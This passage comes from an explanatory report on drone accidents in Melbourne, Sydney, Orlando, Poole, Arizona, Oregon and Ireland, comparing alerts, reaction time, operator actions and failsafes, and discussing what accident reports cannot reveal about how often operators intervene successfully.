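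It is less clear whether failsafes brought the other drones down. According to the ATSB's summary, failsafes led most of them to descend to the water. Damoda, whose analysis the ATSB also reports, found that most drones were still trying to hold position and sank because their motors could not produce enough lift. The screen recording supports Damoda's account, since most drones were still in hold mode when their links failed. But the flight logs came only from drones that stayed dry, so they cannot show what the others did in their last seconds.

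The distance to the public was also too small. The pilot had set an exclusion zone of 47 to 54 m, but the company's rules required at least 70 m for a show at that height. The ATSB calculated that more than 100 m was needed in the actual wind.

The company now flies a test drone before each show, requires two approved pilots and has set fixed points at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that Damoda add a wind alert. Damoda had told the investigators that this was technically possible and under discussion.

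### Sydney and Orlando

At the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, 83 drones operated by the British company Skymagic fell into Darling Harbour and six came down on the boardwalk (DroneXL, 2026). Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that the swarm had 1,000 drones. Nobody was hurt, and the organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows.

A witness whom Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) quotes says a drone fell within metres of people.

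The ATSB (2026) has not yet reported why the drones fell or what the crew did, and expects to complete its report in the last quarter of 2026. It has filed the accident partly under data-link problems, but this is weak evidence of the cause, because it also used that category for Docklands, where the cause was wind.

If the company is right, the Sydney crew had a much easier task than the Docklands crew. About 91% of the Sydney drones could still carry out a command, whereas the wind at Docklands affected nearly the whole swarm. Sydney's smaller loss is therefore not evidence that its crew responded better.

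In Orlando, Florida, the operator decided not to intervene. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a show of about 500 drones beside Lake Eola. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot had not sent the drones the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7°. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they moved to their first formation. One of them hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

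In the Lake Eola drone show crash, no intervention after the collision could have protected the boy. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's final report of September 2026, the drone climbed to about 138 feet and was in the air for less than a minute. A fall from that height takes about three seconds. The geofence was also in the wrong place, because the pilot had not updated it and the whole flight area had shifted 59 feet, bringing it closer to the spectators.

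The pilot then let the show continue although 43 drones were out of control. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged that recovering hundreds of drones mid-show could create new hazards. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. The decision may well have been right, but the safe landing of those drones does not prove it. The pilot later told investigators that another five to ten minutes before launch and a second run through the checklist might have made the difference.

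### Poole: a police drone that could not fly home

On 19 November 2020, a British police officer flew a DJI Matrice M210, a four-rotor drone weighing up to 6 kg, over the town of Poole. The forecast wind at 400 feet was 24 mph, just below the manufacturer's limit of 27 mph, and the target lay downwind. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, gives these times from the drone's log:

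| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:24 | One of two batteries disconnects; a message advises landing as soon as possible |
| 0:48 | Wind reaches 22 mph; the message is "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution." |
| 1:11 | Wind reaches the 27 mph limit; the same message appears |
| 6:37 | The drone is 552 m away and drifting downwind at 7 mph |
| 7:00 | The drone starts a return to launch but makes no progress |
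| 8:28 | The command link fails at a distance of 806 m |
| 10:05 | The working battery is down to 23%, and the drone begins an automatic landing |
| 11:17 | The motors stop after the drone has hit the wall of a house |

The drone came to rest on a first-floor balcony, which was empty.

Unlike the Orlando pilot, the officer had minutes to act, with more than eight between the first message and the loss of the link. But the messages made no sound and disappeared after a few seconds, and the officer had to divide attention between them and the drone. The officer did not recall the advice to land. The same wind message appeared whether the wind was at the limit or below it, and the AAIB considers it reasonable that the officer took "fly with caution" as permission to continue.

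The officer also did not know that the drone had become slower. When the battery disconnected, the software limited the drone's tilt to about 15° instead of the usual 25°. Since drag grows with the square of speed, this would cut the top speed from 36–38 mph to perhaps 27–29 mph. The wind mostly blew at 25 to 35 mph. The manual did not mention the tilt limit, and the screen still showed the disconnected battery as 97% charged.

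On these figures, the drone could make steady progress towards home for only about the first minute. After that, the officer could still have landed it elsewhere or tried to fly back at a lower height, where the wind is usually weaker. The drone's drift fits this pattern, slowing from 7 mph at 393 feet to 3 mph at 232 feet about two minutes later, though the gusts were also changing.

The officer followed the police force's emergency procedure and switched to sport mode, expecting a top speed of 51 mph. The drone flew no faster because the tilt limit also applied in that mode, and changing modes cancelled the return to launch. After the link failed, the drone could only drift until its battery ran low and then land wherever it was.

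The AAIB recommended that DJI add a sound to safety messages and tell the operator to land when the wind exceeds the limit. The police force has since moved to a newer model that displays the wind speed, and trains its pilots to monitor it. This solution still depends on pilots looking at the screen, and in the Docklands accident nobody looked at the wind speed displayed there.

### Delivery drones: a crane, a false altitude and a building

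On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the NTSB's records, gives the sequence for the first drone:

- At about 06:58, ground crews scanned the area from rooftops and found no obstacles.
- Between 07:30 and 08:00, workers raised a mobile crane, which reached a height of about 197 feet.
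- At 09:47:24, the first drone left the delivery centre on a route about 200 feet above the ground.
- At about 09:49, it hit the crane.

The crews scanned twice a day, early in the morning and around midday. If the scans are five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random moment between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. This crane had been up for almost two hours by the time of the collision. An operator could have diverted the first drone during its 99-second flight, but only if someone had reported the crane.

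There was more time to save the second drone. According to its record on NTSB Reports, it left the centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped, and began to fall at 09:58:04. Neither drone's record mentions an alert or an action by a flight monitor, so it is unclear whether anyone at Amazon knew by then that the first drone was down. A simple rule could have prevented the second collision even if nobody understood the first. If a drone stops sending data mid-route, the system holds all departures on that route until a person releases them.

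AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said after an internal review that neither the drones nor the technology behind them had been at fault. Amazon also changed its obstacle checks. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed with Amazon's conclusion, arguing in a comment quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The association has the better argument, even if both drones worked exactly as designed, because a delivery system also includes the scans and the decision to keep launching.

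Amazon had already lost two drones four minutes apart in December 2024, during tests in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did so at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty sensor readings caused the drones' software to register that they had landed. It attributes this to a software update that made the sensors more sensitive to rain, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The accounts agree about the update, which is also in the NTSB's probable cause as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

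A fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds, so nobody could have saved the first drone. Four minutes would have been enough to save the second only if the crew could have landed it without triggering the same fault.

In another test at Pendleton, in February 2025, Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew a second drone above the one they were testing. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the drone being tested descended to get away from the other aircraft and struck an obstacle. Descending to avoid traffic can cause a different accident if the drone doesn't also check what is underneath.

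On 4 June 2023, a delivery drone in Balbriggan, Ireland, hit a building while descending to a customer's address. *Accident involving an Unmanned Aircraft, MNA GEN 3.8, at Balbriggan* (2026), by Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU), states that the impact triggered the drone's flight termination, which released a parachute. The drone came down in a clear area beside the building. This failsafe limited the damage after the collision without waiting for an operator.

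Some alerts come only when the drone is already failing. In Jersey in 2017, a DJI drone displayed a low-voltage warning as all four motors stopped, although it still showed 12 minutes of flight time. The AAIB found that the motors restarted a second later, too late to prevent a crash. A police pilot in Norfolk had one second's warning before a similar drone fell during a search for a missing person, according to Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones*.

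### The cases side by side

| Case and event | Alert given | Time available | Human action | Failsafe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docklands: wind above limit | Position errors, but none for wind | 31 s before the swarm left the wharf | Effective hold command after 68 s | Could not overcome the wind | 427 of 500 drones lost |
| Sydney: cause under investigation | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 89 of about 1,000 drones down |
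| Orlando: wrong flight paths, collisions | None reported; uneven take-off visible | About 3 s once the drone fell | Let the show continue | Geofence in the wrong place | Child seriously injured |
| Poole: wind above limit, battery disconnected | Silent messages, two of them "fly with caution" | About 8 min before the link failed | Tried return and sport mode | Return failed; automatic landing | Drone hit a house |
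| Tolleson, first drone: crane on route | None reported | 99 s of flight, but crane unknown | None reported | None reported | Drone badly damaged |
| Tolleson, second drone: same crane | None reported | Over 7 min before departure | None reported | None reported | Drone badly damaged |
| Pendleton, December 2024: false altitude | None reported | Under 4 s per fall | None possible during the fall | Software itself stopped the motors | Two drones crashed |
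| Balbriggan: building near delivery point | None reported | Unknown | None reported | Parachute after impact | Drone badly damaged |

Slow reactions explain few of these accidents. At Poole there was plenty of time to react, but the messages did not make clear what was wrong. At Docklands the crew saw the errors almost immediately but went nearly a minute without deciding to stop. During the falls at Orlando and Pendleton, even a response in 8.6 seconds, the fastest average in NASA's simulation, would have been too late.

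The best opportunity to intervene often came before take-off. The crews at Docklands and Orlando could have delayed or cancelled their shows, and Amazon could have kept its second drone on the ground in Tolleson. An operator who stops a launch does not have to control drones in wind, rely on a link to them or find a place to land. But stopping a launch may disappoint a client, and no alert prompts the operator to decide.

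### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports give little information about how often operators intervene successfully, because a successful intervention usually leaves no accident to investigate. For example, Wischnewsky brought a Flytrex drone back safely in a sudden gust, and this became public only through a magazine profile.

Accident reports can make operators look much worse than they are, because they cover only accidents. Suppose drones raise 1,000 alerts about dangerous wind, and operators notice 900 of them. If 1% of the noticed alerts and 20% of the missed ones end in an accident, there are 9 accidents after noticed alerts and 20 after missed ones. Investigators would find a missed alert in 69% of accidents, although operators missed only 10% of alerts. The reports would leave out the 891 cases in which an operator noticed the alert and no accident followed.

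Counting flights without accidents can mislead in the opposite direction, because it does not show how well operators handle emergencies. DJI told the AAIB that people make tens of millions of drone flights a year and that nobody had ever died as a result of one, and called drones the safest form of aviation. If success means that nobody died, the Poole flight would count as one because the balcony happened to be empty.

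Many failures also go uninvestigated. FLYING reports that the NTSB declined to investigate an incident with an Amazon drone in Texas. In Ireland, a delivery drone came down in a public park and nobody made the required report to the AAIU, according to The Irish Times' *Man injured by fallen drone propeller while mowing lawn, investigators say* (2024). Confidential reporting schemes such as Britain's CHIRP can collect some of the missing cases, but they depend on voluntary reports.

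Even a thorough investigation relies partly on information from the parties involved. In July 2021 the AAIB sent DJI follow-up questions about the Poole accident, and by December DJI had not answered all of them. The Docklands crew's statement that they would have stopped the show is also hard to test. They made it after the accident, and they had launched even though the pilot suspected the wind was stronger higher up.

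Accident reports can also come too late to help with the equipment they describe. The ATSB took two years to report on the Docklands accident, and the AAIU took almost three to report on the one at Balbriggan. By the time the AAIB published its findings on the Poole accident, DJI had stopped making the drone involved.

Accident reports cannot show how often operators respond in time, but companies could fill much of this gap with data they may already have. A ground control station can record when each alert starts, when the operator gives a command and how the flight ends, including for flights that end safely. Companies could use these records, together with the number of flights, to calculate how often operators respond in time.
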